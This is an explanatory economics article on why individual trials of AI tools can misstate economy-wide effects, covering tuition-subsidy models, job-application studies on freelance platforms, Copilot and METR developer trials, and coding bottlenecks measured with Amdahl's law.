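When everyone is in the same market, researchers can build a mathematical model of it, fit the model to data and simulate a policy with and without price changes. The classic case is the tuition subsidy discussed earlier, which Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998) studied in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* using a model of the American economy of the mid-1980s. People in the model differ in learning ability and initial skills, decide whether to go to college, and save. Firms combine high-school skills, college skills and capital to produce output. The researchers chose parameters that reproduced data on wage growth, enrolment and the capital stock.

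They then simulated a $500 increase in the subsidy, funded by a tax. College attendance rose by 5.3 per cent when the pay for each skill was held fixed, but by only 0.46 per cent when pay could adjust, because the increase in graduates reduced the pay advantage of a degree.

In the model, a policy can also affect people whose choices it doesn't change. A much larger subsidy of $5,000 makes the skills of people who go to college less scarce and the skills of those who don't scarcer. As a result, people who would have gone to college anyway lose about $7,700 in lifetime earnings, before counting the subsidy and the extra tax, while people who don't go in either case gain about $9,500 before the extra tax. Because the subsidy changes both groups' earnings, neither can serve as a control group.

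The weakness of this approach is that it requires many assumptions. For example, the result for the first few years depends on what students expect. The subsidy has little effect from the start if they foresee the fall in graduates' pay, but the short-run effect is close to the 5.3 per cent if they assume today's pay will last.

The assumptions matter even more for universal treatment. With pay fixed, going to college raises earnings by an average of 0.28 in logarithms, or about 32 per cent. When Heckman and colleagues compare a world where everyone goes to college with one where nobody does, the difference is 1.80 in logarithms, which means earnings are about six times as high. The partial-equilibrium figure is therefore much too low for this comparison, although in the same model it was much too high for the effect of a subsidy on enrolment. Under another common assumption, that a skill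 becomes infinitely valuable as it disappears, the comparison would be undefined. Economists can't tell from 1980s data which assumption is right, because nobody has observed an economy with no graduates. They face a similar problem when they model a labour market where everyone uses AI.

### Randomizing prices as well as the treatment

Companies that run online markets can replace some of these assumptions with an additional experiment. Munro and colleagues propose that a platform randomize the treatment and also raise or lower the price each person faces by a tiny random amount, for instance through fees. These changes average out to zero, so they barely affect the market price, but the platform can use them to estimate how much people's outcomes, supply and demand respond to price.

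The method requires data on each person's treatment, price change, outcome, purchases and sales. Researchers first estimate the direct effect by comparing treated and untreated people. They then use the same comparison to estimate how the treatment changes excess demand, which is demand minus supply. The random price changes supply the two remaining quantities in the formula

indirect effect = −(effect of treatment on excess demand) × (effect of price on outcome) / (effect of price on excess demand)

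The indirect effect is the total change in everyone else's outcomes caused by treating one person. Munro and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated market in which freelancers take a job if the price covers their costs. Of those who take one job, 30 per cent also take a second without a reminder, compared with 70 per cent with one.

We can apply the formula to a market where half the freelancers get the reminder and the price is 1.40. At that price, 40 per cent of freelancers work, so a reminder adds an average of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 jobs per freelancer. If the price didn't change, this would add 0.16 × 1.40 = 0.224 in revenue, which is the direct effect. But the price has to fall for clients to buy the extra jobs. A price cut of 1 would close a gap of 2.5 jobs per freelancer between supply and demand, so the price falls by 0.16/2.5 = 0.064. Revenue falls by 2.7 for each unit the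 price falls, so the loss is 2.7 × 0.064 = 0.173 and the net gain is 0.051. Solving the market directly, with everyone reminded and with nobody reminded, gives almost the same answer, 0.052. Universal reminders raise revenue by about 6 per cent, although reminded freelancers earn 31 per cent more than the others.

In simulated experiments with 2,000 people, the estimates averaged 0.227 for the direct effect and −0.173 for the indirect effect. But their standard deviations were 0.06 and 0.05, about as large as the net gain of about 0.05. An experiment of that size could therefore fail to establish whether the net effect is positive or negative.

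The method assumes a large market in which people affect one another only through prices. It would miss delays caused by AI-written applications overwhelming recruiters, or a general loss of trust in polished letters. The sum of the direct and indirect effects is the effect of treating slightly more people, which only approximates the effect of treating everyone. The approximation is excellent in the freelance example, but it could be poor if people respond differently at prices far from today's. Finally, a platform can vary its fees, but nobody can randomly vary wages across a country, so researchers studying wages need to estimate price responses from other data.

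### Modelling how knowledge spreads between firms

When a treatment spreads, prices change and people also learn from one another. A trial can help researchers model this learning too. Brooks, Donovan and Johnson (2023), in *From Micro to Macro in an Equilibrium Diffusion Model*, used an experiment in Dandora, a dense informal settlement on the outskirts of Nairobi. They randomly paired women who ran less profitable businesses with more successful owners, who mentored them for a month. The mentees' profits rose by 19 per cent on average, mostly because they found cheaper supplies, and the mentors' profits did not measurably change.

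In the model, everyone meets a random business owner each quarter and learns from her if she is more knowledgeable. Profits are proportional to knowledge, so a mentee's later profit is proportional to

(own earlier profit)^ρ × (mentor's profit / own earlier profit)^β

Here ρ measures how long an advantage lasts, and β measures how much people learn from someone better. Because the researchers assigned mentors at random, they could estimate β by comparing mentees who had better and worse mentors. They found a β of 0.54, so having a mentor who is twice as profitable raises a mentee's later profit by 45 per cent. They then chose a third parameter, the quality of the people owners ordinarily meet, so that the model reproduced the average difference between mentees and the control group.

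Brooks and colleagues used the model to simulate a policy that helps everyone meet better business owners. Average income rose by 7 per cent when wages stayed fixed and by 11 per cent when wages could adjust. Higher wages led the least successful owners to close their businesses and take jobs, which left better owners for everyone else to learn from. In the tuition model, by contrast, market adjustments nearly eliminated the benefit.

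The trial's average result puts almost no limit on the size of this benefit. When the researchers held the average effect fixed but chose ρ and β arbitrarily, the gain in income ranged from 0.6 to 38 per cent. The estimate of 11 per cent depends heavily on the comparison between better and worse mentors, which is imprecise. The standard error of β is 0.27, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 1.07. The policy is also hypothetical, because the researchers chose the size of the improvement in meetings somewhat arbitrarily.

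The duration of the effect in a trial also doesn't show how large the benefit would be at scale. The mentees' advantage disappeared within about three quarters, but in the model, a higher β makes the advantage fade faster and also produces larger gains for the whole economy. An AI trial could provide evidence on β if researchers randomly paired non-users with more and less skilled users and recorded how much the non-users learned.

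### Adding up the savings task by task

For forecasts about the whole economy, economists often use a much simpler method. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the effect of a small productivity gain on total output depends on the size of the gain and on the share of the economy it affects. *AI Economics* (2026), a personal blog, writes the formula as

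productivity gain ≈ share of wages paid for tasks AI can do × share of those tasks where AI is worth using × labour's share of income × gain per task

The gain here is in total factor productivity, the efficiency with which the economy turns labour and capital into output. If the four figures were 20 per cent, 25 per cent, 60 per cent and 30 per cent, AI would raise productivity by 0.9 per cent. Trials can supply the gain per task, while the other figures come from occupational surveys, cost estimates and national accounts.

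The formula contains no elasticity of demand because, for small changes, a fall in price only transfers money from sellers to buyers. In the translation example, a simple calculation puts the total gain at 20 per cent of spending, while the true figures are between 16.7 and 19.1 per cent. Hulten's theorem is therefore a reasonable guide to the total gain from a modest improvement, but it doesn't show who gets that gain.

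This calculation overstates the gain from large improvements. If AI let each translator finish ten times as many pages, it would give a gain of 900 per cent of the original spending. The true gain would be 432 per cent with an elasticity of 2 and only 90 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5. As translation becomes abundant, each additional page is worth less, and spending shifts to things that AI has not made cheaper.

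Acemoglu's estimate for AI was less than 1 per cent in total over ten years. It is now mainly of historical interest, because it relied on trials of early chatbots. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* (2025) implied a much larger gain, with AI adding 1.8 per cent a year to American labour productivity over ten years, or nearly 20 per cent in total. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had Claude examine 100,000 of its own conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional with and without AI, then aggregated the savings. The two figures are not directly comparable, because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, but this explains only part of the gap. According to *AI Economics*, both estimates used the same formula, so the rest of the gap comes from their inputs.

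Anthropic acknowledged that the estimate might overstate current effects, partly because people also spend time on a task outside the conversation. It then studied how often Claude succeeded at its tasks. Allowing for failures lowered the estimate from 1.8 to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points a year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Bottlenecks, essential tasks that AI cannot speed up, would lower it further. These revisions used conversations from November 2025, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and like the original estimate they leave out gains from better models.

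The forum post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects instead that the method omits AI's most important effects. For example, AI could raise the rate of growth itself by making research more productive, and the post suggests that even fairly mild changes in how researchers work could double productivity growth. This objection also applies to Anthropic's figures, because adding up the time saved on today's tasks doesn't count the value of new discoveries. But the post's estimate depends on assumptions about research that trials of individual workers don't test.

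### How much the answer depends on unknown elasticities

When researchers don't know an elasticity, they can at least report results for a plausible range. In the translation example, two elasticities matter. One is the elasticity of demand, ε. The other, η, is the percentage by which the number of translators rises when their earnings rise by 1 per cent. If both are constant, universal use changes each translator's earnings by a factor of

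1.2^((ε − 1)/(ε + η))

When η is zero, nobody joins or leaves the profession, and this becomes the earlier formula.

| Elasticity of demand (ε) | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16.7% | −5.9% | −3.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +9.5% | +6.3% | +4.7% |
| 5 | +15.7% | +12.9% | +11.0% |

Whether translators gain or lose depends only on whether the elasticity of demand is above or below 1. When people can move between professions, each translator gains or loses less, but a loss never becomes a gain. Researchers who want to know whether translators will benefit should therefore study clients' demand before they study training and career choices.

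Uncertainty about the trial's own result matters less than uncertainty about the elasticity of demand. Suppose the productivity gain could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent and the number of translators stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, universal use would lower earnings by between 9 and 23 per cent, so a larger productivity gain would hurt translators more. With an elasticity of 2, earnings would rise by between 5 and 14 per cent. A larger trial would narrow both ranges without showing which one applies. Evidence that the elasticity lies between 1 and 2 would rule out a loss of earnings, even if the trial's estimate became no more precise.

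## Does AI help with job applications still pay when every applicant has it?

In the example of 100 applicants for ten jobs, AI improved each user's chances by reducing the other applicants' chances, so applicants as a whole gained nothing. Real hiring is more complicated because employers can fill more or fewer jobs, and they use applications to judge who would do the work well. Universal use could help employers choose if AI makes applications clearer, or leave them less informed if it makes good and bad applicants look alike. A large trial and several studies of whole markets address this question, and their results seem at first to conflict.

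### Half a million jobseekers and a writing assistant

Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, studied 480,948 people who registered as jobseekers on an online labour platform in June and July 2021. A random half got software that underlined mistakes in their profile, which serves as a résumé on the platform, and suggested better spelling, grammar and wording. The software could not write text of its own. Many people never finished registering, so the main analysis covers the 194,700 who were approved by the platform and had non-empty profiles.

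The software reduced errors by 5 per cent. Within 28 days, 3.34 per cent of people with the software had found work, compared with 3.09 per cent of the control group, a relative increase of 8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13). Users who found work also earned about 10 per cent more per hour ($19.01 against $17.25). They had not applied for more jobs or asked for higher pay, so Wiles and colleagues think the software changed which workers employers chose.

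Employers did not seem disappointed. They privately rated the users 8.56 out of 10 on average and the non-users 8.63, a difference that is not statistically significant. But this evidence is weaker than the size of the trial suggests, because only about 7 per cent of the users who found work would not have found it without the software, and the average mostly reflects the other users' ratings. The paper's formula for separating the two groups gives these extra hires an average of about 7.6, a point below the rest, with a wide margin of error. Wiles and colleagues calculate that it would be surprising if the extra hires had been 2.4 points worse, but a smaller gap is quite possible.

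They also write that their results "can only describe a partial equilibrium", because the trial could not show whether users took jobs from other people. They expect such losses to be small, since the newcomers in the trial were competing with all the platform's established workers. That is a good reason to expect each person's loss to be small, but the losses may still add up. The software helped about 240 extra people find work. If employers filled no more jobs than before, about 240 other people missed out, most of them probably outside the trial. The published version of *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* suggests that platforms could benefit from building in such software. Whether jobseekers as a whole would benefit depends on the global effect, which the trial did not measure.

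### Clear writing or costly writing

Wiles and colleagues compare two theories of why good writing helps people find work. The clarity theory says that good writing makes an applicant's strengths easier to see. In the signalling theory, which goes back to the economist Michael Spence, good writing is evidence of ability because it takes able people less effort than it takes others.

To see what each theory predicts, suppose half of all workers produce $20 an hour, half produce $10, and employers pay each worker what they expect her to produce.

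Under the clarity theory, only good workers have strengths to reveal, but half of them write too badly to do so. Employers pay $20 to the good workers they can identify. They can't tell the rest from weak workers, so they pay everyone in that group its average value, $13.33. If one good worker who writes badly gets AI, her pay rises to $20. If everyone gets it, all good workers earn $20 and weak workers earn $10, because employers can now tell them apart.

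Under the signalling theory, good workers write tailored letters and earn $20, while weak workers find this too much trouble and earn $10. If one weak worker gets AI, she can send a tailored letter and earn $20. If everyone gets it, the letters all look alike and everyone earns $15.

| Theory | Average gain if one random worker gets AI | Good workers, if all get AI | Weak workers, if all get AI | Average pay, if all get AI |
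|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | +$1.67 | +$3.33 | −$3.33 | no change |
| Signalling | +$5.00 | −$5.00 | +$5.00 | no change |

Both theories predict that a small trial will find a gain, and that the gain in average pay will disappear when everyone has AI. Employers will then know exactly which applicants are good if the clarity theory is right, but will have to guess if the signalling theory is right. The example leaves out the time AI saves and any extra output from putting better people in the right jobs.

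The signalling theory also predicts that employers who hire AI users will be disappointed. Wiles and colleagues found no clear sign of this, so they favour the clarity theory, but they accept that signalling may matter in jobs where writing is part of the work.

### A platform that wrote the letters

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the launch of an AI tool on Freelancer.com in April 2023. With one click, the tool wrote a whole cover letter to match the job description. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans had it, and employers could not see who had used it. The data cover about 5.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. After the launch, workers with access sent about 85 per cent of all applications, and they used the tool for 17 per cent of all applications.

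Cui and colleagues compared how outcomes changed for workers with and without access to the tool, rather than running a randomised trial. Access raised the chance of a callback, defined as a private message from the employer, by 0.43 percentage points. The implied effect of using the tool was 3.56 points, about half the usual callback rate of 7 per cent. These estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the gain faded after two months. The estimates for job offers are too imprecise to be useful.

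Cui and colleagues point out that their comparison violates SUTVA, because workers without the tool compete with those who have it. The size of the problem depends on how many people have access. If the tool only moved callbacks from one group to the other, then with 85 per cent of applications coming from workers with access, a gap of 0.43 points would consist of a gain of 0.06 points for them and a loss of 0.37 points for everyone else. The number of callbacks is not strictly fixed, since employers can message as many applicants as they like. But the share of jobs that led to any callback, a hire or completed work did not visibly change after the launch.

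Tailored letters also became less valuable. Before the launch, a letter that was one standard deviation better tailored had a 0.65-point higher chance of a callback. Afterwards, the difference was only 0.32 points, a fall of 51 per cent. The link between tailoring and job offers weakened by 79 per cent. Employers relied slightly more on workers' past reviews when choosing whom to contact, and the link between review ranking and callbacks strengthened by 5 per cent. These figures compare the same market before and after the launch, so other changes could have contributed, including the release of GPT-4 a month earlier. Allowing for that release gave similar results.

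### When AI blurs the differences between applicants, and when it sharpens them

Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a model in which AI improves every user's letter by the same amount. Suppose it adds 10 points. An employer who thinks there is an even chance that AI wrote a letter will take about 5 points off. An AI user then keeps half of her advantage, while someone who wrote an equally good letter without AI loses about 5 points. The best letters written without AI lose the most, because they look most like AI's.

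In the same model, if every applicant uses the tool, the employer takes 10 points off every letter and ranks the applicants just as she would have without AI. Her confusion comes from not knowing who used the tool, so it is greatest when an intermediate share of applicants use it and disappears when all of them do.

This reassuring result depends on AI helping everyone equally, but on Freelancer.com the best writers' letters improved only half as much as the weakest writers' did. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that applications become less informative if AI helps less talented people more, and more informative if it helps talented people more. Trained artists, for instance, may get much better pictures from an image generator than beginners do, so someone hiring an artist might want all the applicants to use one.

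Cowgill's argument can be added to the model with a single number, g, the factor by which AI multiplies the gaps in letter quality between more and less able people. If ability and chance each accounted for half of the variation in letters before AI, then with universal use

share of variation due to ability = g² / (g² + 1)

Ability accounts for only 20 per cent of the variation if AI halves the gaps, but 69 per cent if AI widens them by half. Universal use can therefore make letters more or less informative. The average gain from AI would not show which, so researchers would also have to compare the gains of strong and weak applicants.

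Cowgill suspects that many tests make AI look harmful to screening because too many people can already score close to full marks, which leaves talented people little room to improve. Harder tests might reverse the result. But the evidence on applications so far suggests that AI makes strong and weak applicants harder to tell apart. According to Cui and colleagues, an experiment by Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright found that AI made employers and investors less accurate at judging applicants and start-up founders, even though the evaluators knew who had used it.

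### A simulated market without informative letters

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, calculate what would happen in the extreme case where employers learn nothing from letters. Their data also come from Freelancer.com, but cover coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. They first use a language model to score how well each letter addresses the job. Before ChatGPT, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in this score as much as a $26 reduction in price. By 2024, that value had fallen to $15.

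The researchers built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT to find out how letters affected who got the work. Each worker knows her own ability and the lowest pay she would accept for the job, called her cost in the model. She chooses what price to bid and how much effort to put into the letter. More effort tends to produce a better letter, though chance also plays a part, and the effort is less of a burden for able workers. Employers see the price, the letter and characteristics such as reputation and country. They use the letter to estimate each worker's ability, then hire the applicant who offers the best value, or nobody.

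Galdin and Silbert could not observe ability or cost directly, so they inferred both from workers' choices. A worker chooses her bid b and effort e to maximise

P(b,e) × (b − c) − C(e,a)

where P is her chance of getting the job, c is her cost, and C is the cost of effort for someone of ability a. The data on hiring show how P varies with bids and effort.

Suppose a worker bids $100 for a job and has a 5 per cent chance of getting it, and each extra dollar would lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points. Bidding a dollar more would gain her 5 cents on average, so if $100 is her best bid, the lower chance of getting the job must also lose her 5 cents. That means she would make a $50 profit on the job, so doing it must cost her $50. Now suppose another minute on the letter would raise her chance by one percentage point, which is worth 50 cents. Since she stopped, that minute must cost her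 50 cents. If another worker faces the same gain but stops only after twice as long, she must find the effort easier, and she counts as more able in the model.

In this model, Galdin and Silbert therefore infer workers' ability from the effort they put into applications. A worker might also spend longer on a letter because she has more free time. But Galdin and Silbert show that workers who spent longer on their applications were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, which supports their interpretation.

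The final step is to simulate the market without the letters. Workers then compete only on price, and employers judge ability from reputation and other visible characteristics. These are poor substitutes for the letters because they explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability.

| Outcome | Change when letters carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
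| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus (the two gains together) | −1% |

Able workers lose out partly because employers can no longer recognise them and partly because they tend to have higher costs, so they can't compete on price. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost lose the most, 24 per cent. Employers get less able workers but pay them less, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Workers would lose more if they did not also save time on writing.

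These figures are best read as an estimate of how much the market could lose from the loss of signalling alone, not as a measurement of what AI did. The simulation uses pre-ChatGPT data, removes signalling and holds everything else fixed, including how well workers do the job and how many apply. In the real market, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, and an application's chance of success fell by 55 per cent. The simulation also assumes that letters become useless and that employers find no new way to recognise ability, but real employers still attached some value to good letters in 2024.

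### Better letters but no more interviews

Freelance platforms are an unusual labour market. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, in *Labor Market Signals*, tested the use of AI in applications for ordinary graduate jobs in the Netherlands. In spring 2024, 137 students wrote a cover letter for an entry-level post at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Only one of two groups could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the relevant firm graded each application without knowing about the groups.

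ChatGPT improved the letters by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants' letters improved most. Yet recruiters were no more likely to say they would interview applicants who had used it. The recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity, and ChatGPT improved neither. It reduced grammatical mistakes by 39 per cent but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. Students repeatedly asked it for help with the passage about their motivation, without much success.

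The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed an 8 per cent increase like the one Wiles and colleagues found. The students also used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the finding about motivation may be out of date.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters assessed some of the same letters. Some were told which letters had been written with AI, while others knew only that some had. Knowing which letters used AI made no difference on average, but it led recruiters to rate the best letters written without AI more highly and to favour their authors for interviews. Recruiters who were not told could identify AI-assisted letters no better than chance. Employers may therefore value letters written without AI but be unable to reward them. Abbas Nejad and colleagues used both experiments to calibrate a model of the labour market and estimated the loss from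 poorer matching at up to 0.8 per cent.

### Saturation or different tools?

The studies differ in much more than the share of applicants with AI:

| Study | Period | Help | Who had it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | 2021 | corrects a profile | half of new jobseekers | 8% more hires |
| Cui and colleagues | 2023 | writes a letter | senders of 85% of applications | more callbacks at first, but tailoring counts for less |
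| Galdin and Silbert | simulated, from data before ChatGPT | makes letters free and uninformative | everyone | fewer able workers hired |
| Abbas Nejad and colleagues | 2024 | helps write a letter | part of a group of 137 students | better letters, no more interviews |

The contrast has two parts, which probably have different causes. Nobody has randomised the share of applicants who have AI, so the exact size of each part is unknown.

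Saturation is the main reason the gain in jobs seen in the trial does not appear in the market. For all applicants to find work 8 per cent more often, employers would have to fill 8 per cent more jobs, but Galdin and Silbert report that the share of jobs filled on Freelancer.com after ChatGPT's release was 97 per cent of its earlier level. Software that only corrects errors could have a different effect, because clearer profiles might persuade some employers to hire when they would otherwise have given up. Nearly 60 per cent of the jobs in Galdin and Silbert's model go unfilled, so there is room for more hiring, but the trial offers no evidence that clearer profiles would cause it.

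The simulated fall in hiring quality depends more on the kind of help applicants get. Galdin and Silbert found that, before ChatGPT, employers paid for evidence that an applicant had engaged with the particular job, but not measurably for good general writing. The 2021 software improved only general writing. Even if everyone had used it, tailoring a letter would still have taken effort, so employers could still have learned something from a tailored letter. The clarity theory may therefore be right about grammar and the signalling theory about tailoring.

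The dates matter too, partly because they reflect how many applicants were using AI. In 2021, employers had little reason to suspect that software had written an application, but by 2024 so many applicants were using AI that employers had good reason to. Callbacks on Freelancer.com faded while the tool kept improving letters as much as before, possibly because employers had learned to discount them, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish this.

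The type of market also affects who would lose from universal use. Everyone in the 2021 trial was new to the platform and had no reviews. If employers respond to AI by relying more on reviews, as they did slightly on Freelancer.com, newcomers could lose from widespread AI use even though it helped them in the trial. Outside such platforms, employers often have no reviews to use. According to *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker* (Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2026), 94 per cent of companies in the Netherlands screen applicants mainly by CV and 80 per cent by letter. If AI makes those documents less informative, employers will need another way to choose, such as interviewing more people or setting tests, and these take time that none of the studies counted.

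## Do workers' productivity gains add up across teams, firms and industries?

In hiring, one applicant's gain can be another's loss. Colleagues are less often rivals, but they depend on one another's work. A programmer's code has to wait for a reviewer, and nobody can shorten a meeting alone. A worker who gets faster may therefore deliver little more until other people change how they work too. Even if her firm sells more as a result, it may only be taking customers from a competitor.

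### From faster tasks to more valuable work

In early 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR had 16 experienced software developers work on their own open-source projects and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39), although the developers thought AI had made them faster (METR, 2026).

The tools in that trial are long out of date. A second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the same developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the first group 18 per cent less time (from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the second group 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed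 were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore left out many of the developers and tasks that AI would have sped up most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers.

AI agents, which work by themselves for a while, also cause interference between tasks. Suppose two tasks take an hour each by hand. With agents, each still takes an hour, but the developer runs both at once. If she records an hour for each, the trial shows no saving, even though she has done two hours' work in one. Some of METR's developers worked on other tasks while they waited for an agent, and said it was hard to report their time.

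As AI spreads, fewer people are willing to work without it in a trial, so researchers may have to compare one AI with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did this. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes, or adapts, an existing AI model. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

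Assigning a fixed task also hides changes in what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, but the dashboard is worth only two hours of her ordinary work. She worked ten times as fast but produced only twice as much value as she usually does in an hour. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both kinds of gain in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Even the lower figures may be too high, since the developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

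### What a worker can change alone

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Half, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to email, documents and video meetings. Workers who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, or 31 per cent less. The average saving for everyone who received the tool, including those who seldom or never used it, was 1.3 hours. This average is the relevant estimate of what a firm would gain from buying licences, unless it can also persuade people to use them.

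The workers used Copilot most often in meetings, but the time they spent in meetings didn't change. They didn't write significantly more documents either, although there were signs that they finished each one faster. Dillon and colleagues think the difference is that people can change how they handle email on their own, but have to coordinate with coworkers to change meetings or responsibilities.

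The trial could therefore understate the gain from full adoption. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences, and the median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot, or 11.9 per cent of the team. A worker who is alone in having automatic meeting summaries may still have to attend because her colleagues expect her, whereas a team in which everyone has them can agree to send fewer people. The term Y(1,1) − Y(1,p) in the earlier formula for the bias would then be positive, and the trial would not measure it.

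In firms where people used Copilot more, a larger share of Copilot users used it in meetings, which suggests that it is more useful in meetings when several people have it. But these firms may also have differed in training or management. And workers with more Copilot users among their close colleagues changed their habits in much the same way as everyone else. Dillon and colleagues conclude that larger changes need time and effort from the whole organisation. This is plausible, but with so few licences in each firm, they could not test what happens when everyone has Copilot.

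Full adoption could also reduce the savings on email. If AI makes messages easier to write, people may send more of them, and their colleagues will have more to read. Like the recruiters' delays, this burden would fall equally on both groups, so the trial would not detect it.

### When the reviewers are already busy

Even if every programmer on a team has AI, other stages of the work can hold the team back. Suppose writing code takes 30 per cent of the time needed to deliver a piece of software, and design, review, testing and release take the rest. The share is realistic: Dubach (2026), on a personal blog, puts it at 25 to 35 per cent. If coding becomes twice as fast, a project that used to take 100 hours takes 70 + 15 = 85. The same people can then deliver 100/85 = 1.18 times as much, or 18 per cent more. In general, if a share s of the work becomes g times as fast,

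overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/g)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers. Even if coding took no time, the other 70 hours would remain, so output could rise by at most 43 per cent.

But the 18 per cent figure holds only if people can use the time they save to work on the other stages. If only a few senior engineers are allowed to approve code, and they are already busy all day, the extra code waits in a queue and the firm delivers no more than before.

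A trial on such a team can be badly misleading. Suppose ten programmers each write one software change a day, reviewers can check 12 a day in random order, and AI doubles the number of changes each programmer writes.

| Programmers with AI | Changes written | Delivered per user | Delivered per non-user | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 11 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 12 |
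| 10 | 20 | 1.2 | – | 12 |

Programmers who use AI always deliver twice as much as those who don't, yet giving it to all of them raises the team's output by only 20 per cent. When half of them have AI, part of the users' advantage comes from displacing non-users' work, because users' changes take up reviewing time that non-users need. A trial can also underestimate AI's benefit. If the reviewers got AI too and could check 20 changes a day, the team would deliver 20. If only the reviewers had AI, the team would still deliver 10, so a trial of AI for reviewers alone would show no benefit.

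### What software firms got from AI agents

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured how much of the gain in coding reaches a firm's output. They used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, including code, project trackers and calendars. The firms had not adopted AI at random, so they compared earlier adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. This comparison assumes that the groups would have followed similar trends without AI.

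Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted AI agents, their engineers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more pieces of code for review. The number of tasks the firms completed and put into use rose only slightly. The increase was not statistically significant, and the researchers can rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. They also checked whether the firms were completing fewer but larger tasks, using machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that tasks had grown.

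These figures alone don't show that reviewers were overloaded, because by Amdahl's law, making 30 per cent of the work 1.3 times as fast raises output by only about 7 per cent, which is well within the range that Chen and Stratton allow. Stronger evidence is that reviews took longer and drew more comments, and that a larger share of the code needed revision. In the 100-hour project, 15 extra hours of review would cancel all the time saved by doubling the speed of coding.

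Chen and Stratton measure each firm's total output, so their estimates already include the effects of congestion and shared knowledge within the firm, but not effects between firms. If adopters win contracts from other firms in the sample, the comparison counts the transfer as a gain.

### Research speed at AI companies

AI companies are useful test cases because nearly all their researchers now use AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tries to work out what this means for research. In the simplest version, coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI doesn't help with the other half. Research output is then

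(amount of code)^0.5 × (amount of other work)^0.5

Eight times as much code therefore makes a researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. Extra code adds less and less to productivity because the researcher's other work doesn't grow with it.

AI also tends to write longer code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the increase in code is 4.4-fold after adjusting for the extra length, and researchers are about twice as productive. Kwa's central guess is that they are 2.5 times as productive, but others at METR disagree.

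The estimate of 2.8 depends little on how easily extra code can replace other research work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 across a fourfold range of the relevant elasticity. But this is a coincidence that holds only when code output has risen about eightfold. If code output rose fortyfold, Kwa's formulas would give anything from 3.6 to 11 over the same range, so the amount of code would be a poor guide to researchers' productivity.

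More productive researchers still have to share computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing to the power 0.45. With a fixed amount of computing, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress only 1.8 times as fast. In this calculation, an eightfold gain in code less than doubles the company's pace of progress.

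A trial would probably miss the last of these losses. A single researcher who gets AI agents can run more experiments without noticeably delaying anyone. If all her colleagues get them too, they all compete for the same chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests how scarce these chips are. When new security rules restricted work on one class of models in August, computing for that class's training experiments fell by 59 per cent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing.

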